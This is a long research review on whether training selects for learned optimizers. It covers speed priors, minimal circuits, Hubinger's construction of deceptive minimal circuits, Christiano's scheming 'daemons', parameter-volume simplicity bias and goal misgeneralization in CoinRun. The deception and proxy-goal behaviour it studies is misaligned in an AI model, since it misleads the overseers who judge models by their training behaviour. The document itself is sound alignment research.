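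The third way is to set a fixed time limit. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) contrasts Levin's measure with one that considers only programs that finish within t steps and ranks those by length alone, so finishing early gives a program no advantage. This is the closest of the three to an ordinary neural network, which sends each input through the same layers once, so changing its weights doesn't change its running time.

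### A search and a table under each measure

Suppose a task has a million possible situations, with ten possible responses in each. Storing one response takes about 3.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of ten, so a table of all the right answers takes about 3.3 million bits. A 600-bit program instead finds each answer by a search that takes 10^20 steps.

| Way of counting | Search | Table |
|---|---|---|
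| Description length | 600 bits | 3.3 million bits |
| Levin's measure | about 666 bits | about 3.3 million bits |
| Circuit size | about 10^20 gates | several million gates |
| Budget of 10^9 steps per answer | too slow by a factor of 10^11 | within budget |

Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the search's 10^20 steps add only about 66 bits. Counting the time for all million answers instead of one would add another 20 bits, and the search would still score far lower than the table. If each step needs at least one gate, though, the search requires an enormous circuit, while the table needs only a few gates per answer. With a budget of 10^9 steps, the search would run out of time before producing any answer.

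The measures also give different thresholds for how large a task must be before search counts as simpler than a table of answers. By Levin's measure, the table must have more than about 200 answers. By circuit size, it would need something like 10^19 answers.

The budget excludes only the complete search. A program could also stop after 10^9 steps and return the best answer it had found. A blind search would have covered one part in a hundred billion of the possibilities by then, so its answer would probably be poor, but a search guided by good heuristics might find a very good one. A set of heuristics without any search might also fit the budget and be much shorter than the table.

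### Can the smallest circuit be a learned optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a running-time penalty works against their own argument, because it favours heuristics that training has worked out in advance. They added that developers usually spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, which also favours doing most of the work during training. They therefore conjectured, in what they called speculation, that neither the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem nor the shallowest one can be a learned optimizer. The shallowest circuit has the fewest gates on its longest path from input to output, so it is the fastest if all the gates can work in parallel.

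Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, similarly thought the smallest circuit would store something like the memorized results of a search, compressed where possible, but he qualified this view in an online discussion. A circuit can imitate a program that runs for t steps using at most roughly t² gates. If the number of steps in a search grows exponentially with the length of the input, so does the size of the circuit that imitates it. A circuit that memorizes every answer also grows exponentially, because the number of possible inputs doubles with each extra bit, so the two circuits are roughly the same size. Memorizing takes a smaller circuit only if the search is slower than this.

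A search can quickly find a route through a drawing of a maze. A maze of 100 by 100 squares takes at least 10,000 bits to draw, so there could be 2^10,000 drawings to memorize, whereas a path-finder needs to visit each of the 10,000 squares only once. This makes the conjecture doubtful for tasks with efficient searches but doesn't refute it, because a circuit that neither searches nor memorizes might be smaller still. Mathematicians can rarely prove that a given circuit is the smallest possible.

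In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked a narrower question, whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, his term for an agent with its own aims that solves the problem only because doing so serves them. A circuit that contains a search is not necessarily a daemon, since it may be searching for a solution to the problem itself. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real difficulty for the universal prior, which puts no limit on computation, but he suspected that they would disappear if only computation were penalized. A daemon has to work out that it should predict well. A smaller circuit could leave out this reasoning and simply predict well, and it would then be unable to decide to do otherwise.

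Christiano explains why this intuition is hard to prove. The obvious strategy is to give a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit without one. But a circuit's parts can be tangled together, in the extreme case by cryptography, and then no efficient procedure could separate the daemon's problem-solving from its scheming. There is also no precise definition of a daemon. Christiano doubted that the question mattered much in itself, since realistic training methods strongly prefer simplicity as well as limiting computation. He mainly wanted the concepts that finding an answer would require.

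### Hubinger's construction

Three months after the 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger gave a conditional answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. He calls a model deceptive if it does well in training and then fails in a harmful way elsewhere. His argument concerns tasks that are themselves learning problems, such as "classify this image according to these training examples". Suppose that for some set of such tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average searches for a good policy and then runs it. Suppose also that the policy it finds for one task in the set is deceptive. Then there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

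To prove this, Hubinger combines the whole set into one large task, which starts by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then stays in that task. A circuit's average score on the large task is therefore the same as its average score over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest one that reaches the required score. By assumption, that circuit behaves deceptively on one of the original tasks, so it also behaves deceptively on the large task.

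A running-time penalty applies to the whole circuit, but the circuit's internal search may choose policies by some other standard, such as shortness, so even the fastest search method may not find the fastest policies. Hubinger calls this a problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and concludes that a running-time penalty can't be a complete safety measure, although it might still be part of one.

One commenter observed that the proof works for any property in place of deceptiveness and never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. Hubinger agreed, and replied that the story about search is meant to make the premises plausible. The important premise is that learning is sometimes the way to solve a set of tasks that takes the least computation. If so, the smallest circuit for those tasks is a learned optimizer, and the conjecture that Hubinger had co-written in June is false.

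Another commenter doubted this premise. The commenter argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a program that recognizes images directly, but such a program would be faster if someone could find it. The smallest circuit is by definition the one that someone with unlimited patience would find, so it should contain the result of any search instead of running the search. Hubinger answered that there can be too many results to store in a table. A circuit that has to find the lowest point of many different bowl-shaped functions would probably do best by following the slope downhill, as gradient descent does. The commenter agreed that a table wouldn't work there, but still expected very good heuristics to beat a general method.

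*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews the arguments for and against a running-time penalty, usually called a "speed prior", and agrees with Hubinger on this. It reports the hope that a steep penalty would eliminate the extra reasoning that deception requires, but argues that when tasks are varied enough and models are large enough, preferences for speed and simplicity both favour models that learn. The maze comparison makes this argument credible for problems with fast general methods, but for other problems it remains a guess about which circuits exist.

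### Vendrov's objection

Vendrov denies the premise for realistic networks. He was responding partly to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, who had written that training would probably not produce a set of rules triggered by different situations, because such a set is much less compact than a search with simple objectives. Vendrov thinks this argument treats training like the work of a human programmer, who looks for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly. When running time doesn't matter, that program is usually some kind of search.

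Training a network is a different problem because the network's computation and memory are limited. Vendrov's illustrative network has at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to get the best approximate solution within those limits. Search makes the program shorter, but this matters much less here because search uses computation and memory that could have gone into a better direct policy. Gradient descent would need a strong bias towards short programs to make up for this, and Vendrov doubts that it has one. He concludes that nobody really knows what kinds of programs gradient descent is biased towards, but that they are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe.

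A rough calculation shows how tight such limits are. The network can perform 5 billion operations per answer. If predicting and scoring one candidate move takes 50 million of them, spread over five steps, the network can evaluate at most 100 candidates, in chains of at most ten. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, each with about 30 replies, so the network could not evaluate every line two moves deep, even if it used all its operations on the search.

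The argument has several caveats. Vendrov applies it only to search, and thinks that gradient descent may well produce models that represent a desired outcome and steer toward it, as a thermostat does. He also expects search in environments with few regularities to exploit. An agent that faces a new random maze each time has no shortcuts to learn, so search adds little or no running time, and a preference for simplicity could be enough to select it. Evolution, the standard example of a process that produced optimizers, had to pass its designs through a genome much smaller than the brain it describes. Gradient descent sets every weight directly and has no such bottleneck, though future training methods might, for example if they spread training over many computers with slow connections.

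One commenter objected that search seems central to what humans can do, and asked what an equally capable system without search would look like. Vendrov credited human success more to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations. He gave AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, as an artificial example. It plays extremely well, and he thought it very probably doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both show that strong play doesn't require a search designed by a program's makers, but their play doesn't reveal what their networks compute. The same is true of networks that researchers have since trained to play strong chess with no search program attached.

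The argument is weaker where a direct policy no longer improves much with more computation. If doubling the computation behind a network's first guess makes it only slightly better, using the extra computation to check a few alternatives may help more. AlphaGo uses a policy network to suggest moves and a tree search to check them.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth agreed that listing possible actions and checking each one is very inefficient, but he calls that brute force and thinks a good search does little of it. A few days after Vendrov's essay appeared, Wentworth gave two more reasons to expect search in trained networks, and the essay now lists them among its caveats.

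General methods exist for producing heuristics. Relaxation, for example, drops some of a hard problem's constraints and uses the solution of the easier problem as a guide. If you remove the walls from a maze, the length of the shortest route is just the distance to the exit. The search algorithm A* can use this distance to decide which squares of the real maze to explore first. On an open grid with a target 100 squares to the east, a search that spreads out evenly in all directions covers about 20,000 squares, while A* can head almost straight for the target and visit about 100. Walls reduce this advantage, but the same method still applies. It also works for sliding-block puzzles, delivery routes and timetables, which all have constraints that can be dropped. A short program can therefore save a lot of running time on many different problems, and a network wouldn't have to learn separate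 heuristics for each.

The other reason is that search problems contain smaller search problems. A route from one coast to the other is made up of routes between cities along the way. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can solve these smaller problems too, so a network that learned it once could reuse it for each of them. This favours a general search, which can be given different goals, over one with a single goal built in.

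Vendrov accepted, contrary to his essay, that relaxation is a strong reason to expect networks to develop something like A*, and said that Wentworth had shifted his view substantially. He accepted the point about smaller problems only for recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has separate weights in each layer, and one pass through it has no loop in which to reuse a procedure. He kept his original claim that the 2019 compression argument fails for current methods. In his view, gradient descent tends toward solutions with small weights, which is different from tending toward short programs.

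His objection therefore holds only in a narrower form than the essay's title suggests. Limited time is a strong argument against searches that work through many candidates, but a much weaker one against searches that try a few well-chosen ones. Neither of them showed whether a network can learn a method as general as relaxation and fit it into a few dozen layers.

### What counts as search

Some of this disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Wentworth uses it for any process that takes in any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, whatever method it uses. People solving a hard problem may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and spend most of their effort on analogies and smaller problems. Wentworth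 regards this as an advanced form of search, while Vendrov calls it "not very search-like".

Gauss–Jordan elimination, the schoolbook method for solving several linear equations at once, shows the difference more clearly. It calculates the solution directly, without trying any wrong ones. Vendrov finds it strange to call this a search, but thinks Wentworth's description would include it. Another commenter worried that the description would cover any way of solving problems, even a lookup table. Wentworth replied that a method doesn't count if it works on only a few kinds of problem.

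The 2019 paper's definition of an optimizer is closer to Vendrov's usage, so a network could fall outside that definition and still accept a wide range of goals and pursue them competently. Vendrov suspects that systems that compare many candidates are more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations than equally capable systems that don't, but he offers this only as an intuition.

Demski had drawn a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), written in response to the paper on learned optimizers. A selection process can construct any of its options, get feedback on its quality, and try again, and only the final output matters. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that improves a candidate solution by repeated random changes. A control process takes a single path through the world and can't go back. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer using its sensor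 readings, and every adjustment affects what it can do next.

The paper's definition covers selection but not control. It rightly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, which achieve complex ends in complex environments with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile that had a simple model of the world, stored its objective explicitly and calculated its course from a formula would not be an optimizer in the paper's sense either, because it would never compare alternatives. Demski thinks systems become agent-like before they contain a search. If he is right, a tight limit on running time doesn't rule out agents. It may favour fast controllers, some of which have explicit goals.

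However, the simplicity argument doesn't automatically apply to controllers. A missile's steering formula is short only because pursuing a moving target has a simple solution, and nobody has shown that a task as varied as chess has one.

Demski admits that his distinction between selection and control is blurry. A chess program is a controller, because it has to play each game well from start to finish, but it contains a selection process that compares moves. A clever selection process also contains something like a controller, which decides what to evaluate next and can't recover the computation it has used. He considers several ways to draw the line, such as by whether feedback is perfect or whether only the final result matters, and finds a counterexample to each. He suggests that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

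In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes optimizers by when they do their computation. A direct optimizer works out an answer for each new situation, as a tree search does. An amortized optimizer first learns a mapping from situations to answers, then applies it. "Amortized" is an accounting term for spreading a large cost over many uses. Suppose learning the mapping takes 10^15 steps and each use takes a million, while a direct search takes 10 billion steps per answer. After about 100,000 answers, the learned mapping has taken fewer steps in total. Levin's measure reflects the time needed to find a program and run it once, so it does not include this saving.

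Amortizing has disadvantages too. A chess program that learns a mapping needs millions of games to train on and may do badly in positions unlike any of them, whereas one that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation. Direct optimizers can keep improving as they get more computation, but they have difficulty when there are many possible actions, or when chance and hidden information make the future hard to predict. Many systems combine the two approaches, and Millidge thinks future AI will probably do the same, relying mostly on amortization. He notes that people already mix habit and planning in this way.

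In these terms, the simplicity argument claims that training an amortized optimizer may produce a direct one inside it. Millidge thinks this is possible because the best way to get the right answer to some problems may be to solve them on the spot. But direct optimizers generally need many rounds of calculation and the ability to follow branching possibilities. A single pass through a present-day network has a fixed length and no loops, so he thinks a powerful search would be quite hard to build inside it. He says he is fairly uncertain about this and that larger networks or new designs could change it.

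The limit on running time also applies only to a single pass. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model that can save intermediate results and return to them has much more time to compute, which lowers the implicit penalty on search. Millidge distinguishes a search within one pass from one spread over many, in which each pass leaves information for the next. Language models can do this when they reason in writing, because each word they produce becomes part of the input to the next pass.

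## Which programs gradient descent favours

Gradient descent lowers the loss without computing program length. If training tends to settle on compact programs, as the simplicity argument requires, something else must cause that tendency. The best-studied candidate is that some behaviours result from far more weight settings than others.

### Parameter volume

Parameter volume is the share of possible weight settings that implement a given behaviour. For example, a network might have 20 weights, each with 16 possible values. If a behaviour appears whenever five particular weights have the right values, whatever the other 15 are, a random setting has a 1 in 16^5 chance of producing it, or about one in a million. If a behaviour needs ten weights to have the right values, the chance is about one in a trillion.

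Weights can be free to vary for several reasons. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its output doesn't reach the rest of the network, so holding that one weight at zero may free a thousand incoming ones. If two neurons respond identically, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can rise as the other falls. Many weights also need only be roughly right, and doubling the acceptable range of a weight doubles the volume.

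The universal prior has the same structure. Suppose we fill a 100-bit memory with coin flips and a program uses only the first 30 bits. The other 70 can be anything, so the program's share of all possible memories is 2^−30. A 40-bit program's share is about a thousand times smaller. In the network, requiring exact values for five four-bit weights fixes 20 bits and gives a share of 2^−20. We can therefore treat any parameter volume as a length in bits, in the network's own "language".

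If training picked at random among all the weight settings that fit the data, the probability of each behaviour would be proportional to the volume of weight settings that produce it. This supports the simplicity argument only if simple behaviours tend to have more volume in real networks and gradient descent resembles a random pick.

### Drawing weights at random

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured volume in a very small network. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 neurons and outputs a 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a behaviour is a string of 128 outputs, and there are about 3 × 10^38 possible strings. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each string appeared.

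Some strings came up again and again in ten billion draws, whereas if all strings were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies closely followed a law under which about 1% of all weight settings produce the most common string, about half as many produce the second, a third as many produce the third, and so on. If this law holds for every string, the most common is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least common. That figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

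The frequent strings were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated description length with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives low scores to strings that repeat earlier patterns. Other measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. A larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs also showed a bias towards simplicity, though there the measure of complexity was the share of images close to a point where the network's answer changes.

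A theorem from algorithmic information theory explains part of this. For maps that are themselves simple and send many inputs to the same output, the probability of an output x from a random input satisfies

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b),

where K(x) is an approximate description length and a and b depend on the map but not on x. Here the inputs are weight settings and the outputs are behaviours. The inequality guarantees that complex behaviours are rare. It doesn't guarantee that any given simple behaviour is common, or even that a map is biased at all, so the experiments are needed as well.

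Those experiments could not show that the bias makes trained networks generalize, because nobody had a way to weaken it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which makes networks with a certain type of neuron chaotic. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of the same kind of task and tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target string was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the strings that fit the training data did no better than chance.

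Even the weakly biased network strongly favoured simple strings. The researchers estimate that its simplest strings were about 10^25 times more likely than the average string. This was not enough to offset the greater number of complex strings, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each string falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. If the probability falls only as 2^−0.9K, strings that are 100 bits more complex are together about a thousand times more likely. Ordinary networks come close to exact cancellation, so a particular simple function is far more likely than a particular complex one, but simple functions as a group have no great advantage until the training data rule out most of the complex ones.

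### Does gradient descent resemble random sampling?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a few examples at a time.) They trained a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits on 10,000 images, stopped when it made no training errors, and recorded its answers on 100 new images. They repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. The 100 images have about 10^30 possible sets of answers.

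The comparison required knowing which answers random weights would give when restricted to those that fit all 10,000 training images. Drawing such weights directly is infeasible, so the study used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. A million draws from it gave 913 sets of answers that gradient descent had also produced. These sets accounted for 97.7% of the results of gradient descent and 99.96% of the results of random sampling. A few tens of them made up 90% of the total for both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for a given set usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

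The match also held, though somewhat less closely, for other variants of gradient descent, for pictures of clothing and for film reviews. The 2025 study found that the same idea closely predicts the complexity of the functions that networks learn by gradient descent. The prediction is the distribution of complexity for random weights, multiplied by the chance that a function with a given error rate fits all the training examples. For instance, a function wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples.

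Other experiments had given conflicting answers, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Peleg and Hein guessed weights until a network fit its training data, and the resulting networks generalized worse than those trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics and found that random settings generalized about as well. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used many more.

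Pakman and his co-authors tested the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images and networks of roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. Their method flips a few weights at a time and favours moves toward combinations of training and test accuracy it has visited less often. They estimated how many weight settings have each combination from the corrections needed to keep the visits even. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. With little data, then, the training method affects which solution emerges, and volume alone is a poor guide to the outcome.

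These results make it plausible that volume explains much of what small classifiers learn, but they are weaker evidence about agents. Both sampling methods identify a function by its outputs, so they cannot distinguish a search from heuristics that give the same answers, and none of the tasks requires planning. The 2025 paper suggests that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the simplicity bias of random weights.

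### From program length to weights

Several theoretical results connect short programs with networks more directly. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) defines a small programming language with variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-statements and loops. The paper shows how to convert any program in this language into a network that gives the same outputs for all inputs up to a chosen limit N. It measures the network's description length by compressing its list of weights, using a shorthand for repeated stretches.

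Suppose a program has L statements and V variables, and no value in it ever exceeds B. Its network then has a description length of at most a constant times L³V² ln B. By the usual counting argument for short descriptions, the shortest network that fits n examples then has an average error rate on new ones of at most a constant times

L³V² ln B / n.

One example is recognizing primes. The shortest network that fits n random numbers up to N, each labelled "prime" or "not prime", has an error rate of at most a constant times ln N / n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so always answering "not prime" already gives an error rate of 1/ln N. To do clearly better, n has to be much larger than (ln N)², which is about 190 when N is a million.

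The theorem concerns the shortest network, and gradient descent may find a different one. A network with a short description can also have a small parameter volume. The prime-testing program uses a loop inside a loop to try every product of two numbers, and an ordinary feedforward network has to lay out these steps as repeated blocks of weights. The shorthand describes the repeated blocks in few bits, but random weights have to hit the right values in every block separately. If a block fixes 50 bits and appears 20 times, describing all 20 copies takes a little over 50 bits, but their parameter volume is 2^−1,000.

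In a network whose layers don't share weights, parameter volume behaves more like circuit size than program length. This puts search at a disadvantage, because a search program is short only when repeated steps can reuse the same code, and such a network needs separate weights for each repetition. Networks that reuse weights, such as recurrent ones, avoid at least part of this penalty.

Theories based on the size of the weights face a similar ambiguity. Many training methods include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Vendrov objected that a tendency toward small weights is different from a tendency toward short programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) challenges that distinction by presenting the smallest possible weight norm (the square root of that sum) as a measure of description length. It also cites a closely related 2025 proof by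 Jacot, which equates weight norm with the size of a binary circuit. Whether the norm measures description length or circuit size matters a great deal for search, and the answer could differ between architectures. In either case, training with weight decay may end with a norm well above the minimum.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes volume precise for weights that vary smoothly. It describes how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as we require a lower loss. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂, when the right output is always zero. The loss is (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. The table compares this loss with two others when both weights lie between −1 and 1.

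| Loss | Share of settings with loss below one in a million | Equivalent length |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.00008% | 20.3 bits |
| w₁² | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| (w₁w₂)² | 0.8% | 7.0 bits |

The last column gives the number of halvings that reduce the whole square to the given share. This is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a good enough setting, which connects the theory to description length. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the share shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for the first loss and ½ for the other two, and a logarithmic factor also makes the last one's volume larger. Redundant weights lower the coefficient, so a network that uses few of its weights has more volume and a shorter description. The main theorems concern Bayesian learning, which weighs all settings by how well they fit, and they apply to gradient descent only to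 the extent that it behaves similarly.

Depth also affects simplicity bias. Fink (2026) proves in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* that as a certain layered machine gets deeper, its outputs first approach the probabilities that the universal prior would give them. With still more layers, the machine ends up computing only "true" or "false". This can't hold for every kind of layered machine. According to *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020), deep random circuits of AND gates end up computing a single function, while circuits of majority gates, which output whatever most of their inputs say, spread evenly over all functions and so have no simplicity bias. The bias therefore depends on the machine's design and starting weights, as the experiments with chaotic networks also indicate.

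### Furman's hypothesis and its two gaps

In his January 2026 essay, Furman argues from what researchers have found inside networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to dog heads takes its input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and a neuron for cars builds on neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for many objects. Small networks trained on arithmetic can also move from memorized answers to a general method late in training.

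Furman also gives indirect evidence. Learning an arbitrary function of a million pixels would take an impossible number of weights, so the functions that networks do learn must have structure, which he thinks is that of a program built from simple steps. A network that can memorize randomly labelled images will generalize if the labels are correct, as one would expect if training finds a short program when there is one. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, as if they had found the same solution.

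This is a reasonable argument that networks learn structure, but not that they learn search. A dog-head detector that combines an eye detector and a snout detector is both a program in Furman's sense and a heuristic. Training could favour short programs made of simple parts and still produce only layers of heuristics.

Most networks are also far less readable than these examples. In reply, Furman cites an experiment in which researchers used neuroscience methods to study a microprocessor running Atari games. They measured and disabled individual transistors but could not determine how the chip worked, even though it was running programs. This shows that an unreadable network may still contain a program, but it gives no reason to think that any particular network does.

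Furman names two gaps in his own theory. One is the representation problem. If the weights of a network that contains a subroutine change smoothly into those of a network with the same architecture that lacks it, the behaviour changes smoothly too, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. Furman sees a clue in neurons that never become active. A network that has them acts like a smaller network, so effective size can differ from one region of weight space to another, and singular learning theory studies this kind of redundancy. Until someone solves the problem, "the length of the program that this network runs" has no agreed definition, and the claim that training makes the program short is hard to test.

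The other gap is the search problem. Known approximations to universal induction take exponential time, while gradient descent uses only the local slope of the loss and finishes in practical time. Furman doesn't know how gradient descent could favour programs by their structure, or find good ones so fast. Since the loss depends on the weights only through the function they compute, he expects the explanation to lie in how weights map to functions. He suggests, an idea he calls speculative, that programs that share parts may lie close together, with simple ones on the way to complex ones, so that training could build up a solution piece by piece.

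### Short in code and simple in weights

We could measure how simple a trained model's algorithm is by rewriting it as ordinary code and counting the characters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity". Gradient descent doesn't rewrite the algorithm as code, so any bias it has towards some algorithms must depend on how the weights implement them, for instance how many weights an algorithm uses and how exact those weights have to be.

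A function that requires a very long program can still be easy for gradient descent to learn. One example is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of patternless numbers that turns a list of 1,000 inputs into a list of 1,000 outputs. At 16 bits per number, the matrix takes 16 million bits, and no program for it is much shorter. A neural network can represent it with a single linear layer, and gradient descent learns it easily from enough examples. Training the same layer on a matrix with a very short description, such as one that copies its input, would not be much easier.

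The experiments on small networks find that simpler functions occupy more volume in parameter space, but they measure the complexity of short strings of outputs, not the length of a planning algorithm. *Solomonoff induction* points out that every predictor favours what is simple by some measure, so the question for learned agents is whether search is simple by the network's measure.

### Reachability

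A solution can be simple by every measure above and still be out of reach if no series of small, steadily improving weight changes leads to it from the starting network. Suppose the right answer is 1 if an odd number of bits in a secret subset of the 100 input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Specifying the subset takes only 100 bits, compared with 16 million for the matrix. But a guess that is wrong about only one bit of the selection gives the right answer exactly half the time, which is no better than chance, so the loss gives almost no indication that the guess is close. With the matrix, moving any number toward its correct value lowers the loss a little, so gradient descent can keep improving in small steps.

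Gradient descent may or may not be able to build an internal search gradually. A part that generates candidate plans is useless without a part that scores them, and the scores are useless unless another part uses them to choose a plan. If all three have to appear together, training may never find them. Training can learn heuristics sooner because each one helps by itself. Once heuristics handle most situations, only the remaining errors push the weights toward a better method.

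Search may develop gradually from heuristics. A network that plays a game well probably already has some way to suggest moves and some way to judge positions. Checking whether its second-ranked move leads to a better position than its first would then immediately improve its play, and checking a third might too. Gradient descent could therefore build a small search in steps. Whether it does depends on the architecture and the task, and is hard to predict from program length.

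### The comparison with the genome

Vendrov's contrast between evolution and gradient descent depends on how little information a genome can hold. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which is more than 10,000 for every bit of the genome. The genome is too small to list the strength of each connection, so it has to encode general rules for growing a brain and for learning, and the brain acquires the details during life.

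Gradient descent has no such limit. Training can fill a billion weights with heuristics, and nothing forces it to compress those heuristics into a short recipe. In this respect, the genome is more like the short code that sets up the network and its training than like the trained weights.

A network whose training data contain far more detail than its weights can store does have to use those weights efficiently, and a method that works in many situations saves space. This pressure favours fitting as much useful behaviour as possible into a fixed number of weights. It favours search only if search is the best use of that space, given how little computation the network can do for each answer.

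### Comparing search with heuristics

None of these experiments measures whether a search-based solution occupies more parameter volume than a set of heuristics that performs equally well. If the simplicity argument rests on volume, it requires this to be true. A direct test would use a task that networks can solve either way, such as finding routes through small mazes, and estimate how many weight settings implement each kind of solution at the same level of performance.

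Drawing weights at random could not do this, because the volumes may be as small as 2^−1,000. Methods like the one Pakman and his co-authors used can reach much rarer settings, but researchers would still have to inspect the networks to tell which of them search. An easier test would start from one network of each kind and see how far its weights can move before performance drops. This would measure only the regions around those two networks and miss equally good solutions elsewhere.

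Those other solutions could together outweigh the search. Suppose each set of heuristics takes 50 more bits to specify than the search, but 2^60 different sets do equally well in training. Each set would then be much less likely than the search, but together they would have about a thousand times its volume. A random pick among good solutions would nearly always produce heuristics, but a measurement that compared the search with a single set would wrongly favour the search.

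## Whether the simplest goal is the intended one

If training produces a model that pursues a goal, that goal could differ from the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gave a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards in every training maze. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the doors, head for the red objects, or do nothing sensible.

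"Reach something red" is a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one during training but may not elsewhere. For a network whose only input is pixels, red may well be simpler than "door", because it can be detected from a single colour value. A preference for simple programs could then produce a goal-directed model with the wrong goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect proxies. Many goals usually fit the training data and only one of them is the intended goal, so the simplest is probably one of the others. This argument is less convincing if the intended goal is itself very short, such as winning at chess. Proxies also save computation. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but a child avoids stubbing a toe because it dislikes pain, without working out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A running-time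 penalty may therefore have mixed effects, since it makes an internal search less likely but, if one develops anyway, favours a goal that takes little computation to work out.

### CoinRun

The 2019 paper contained no experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

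In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels varied, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. However, it missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see coins.

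Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they scattered the cheese over a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

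A few exceptions in the training data may therefore not be enough. If the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions in only 1% of levels, an agent that follows the proxy still earns about 99% of the available reward. Training that stops slightly short of the maximum may leave the agent following the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for training that approximately maximizes average reward. The paper also proves that training to minimize the agent's largest expected regret is robust to the problem. Regret on a level is the difference between the best possible reward there and the reward the agent gets. Under this objective, the rare levels count in full because the proxy does worst on them. But no training objective can help if the two goals call for the same actions in every available level.

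CoinRun also shows how hard it can be to say what an agent's goal is. The training method uses an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept moving right through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the critic's estimates were highest. The actor had therefore learned something different from the critic, and "move right" describes it better than "reach the wall" or "get the coin".

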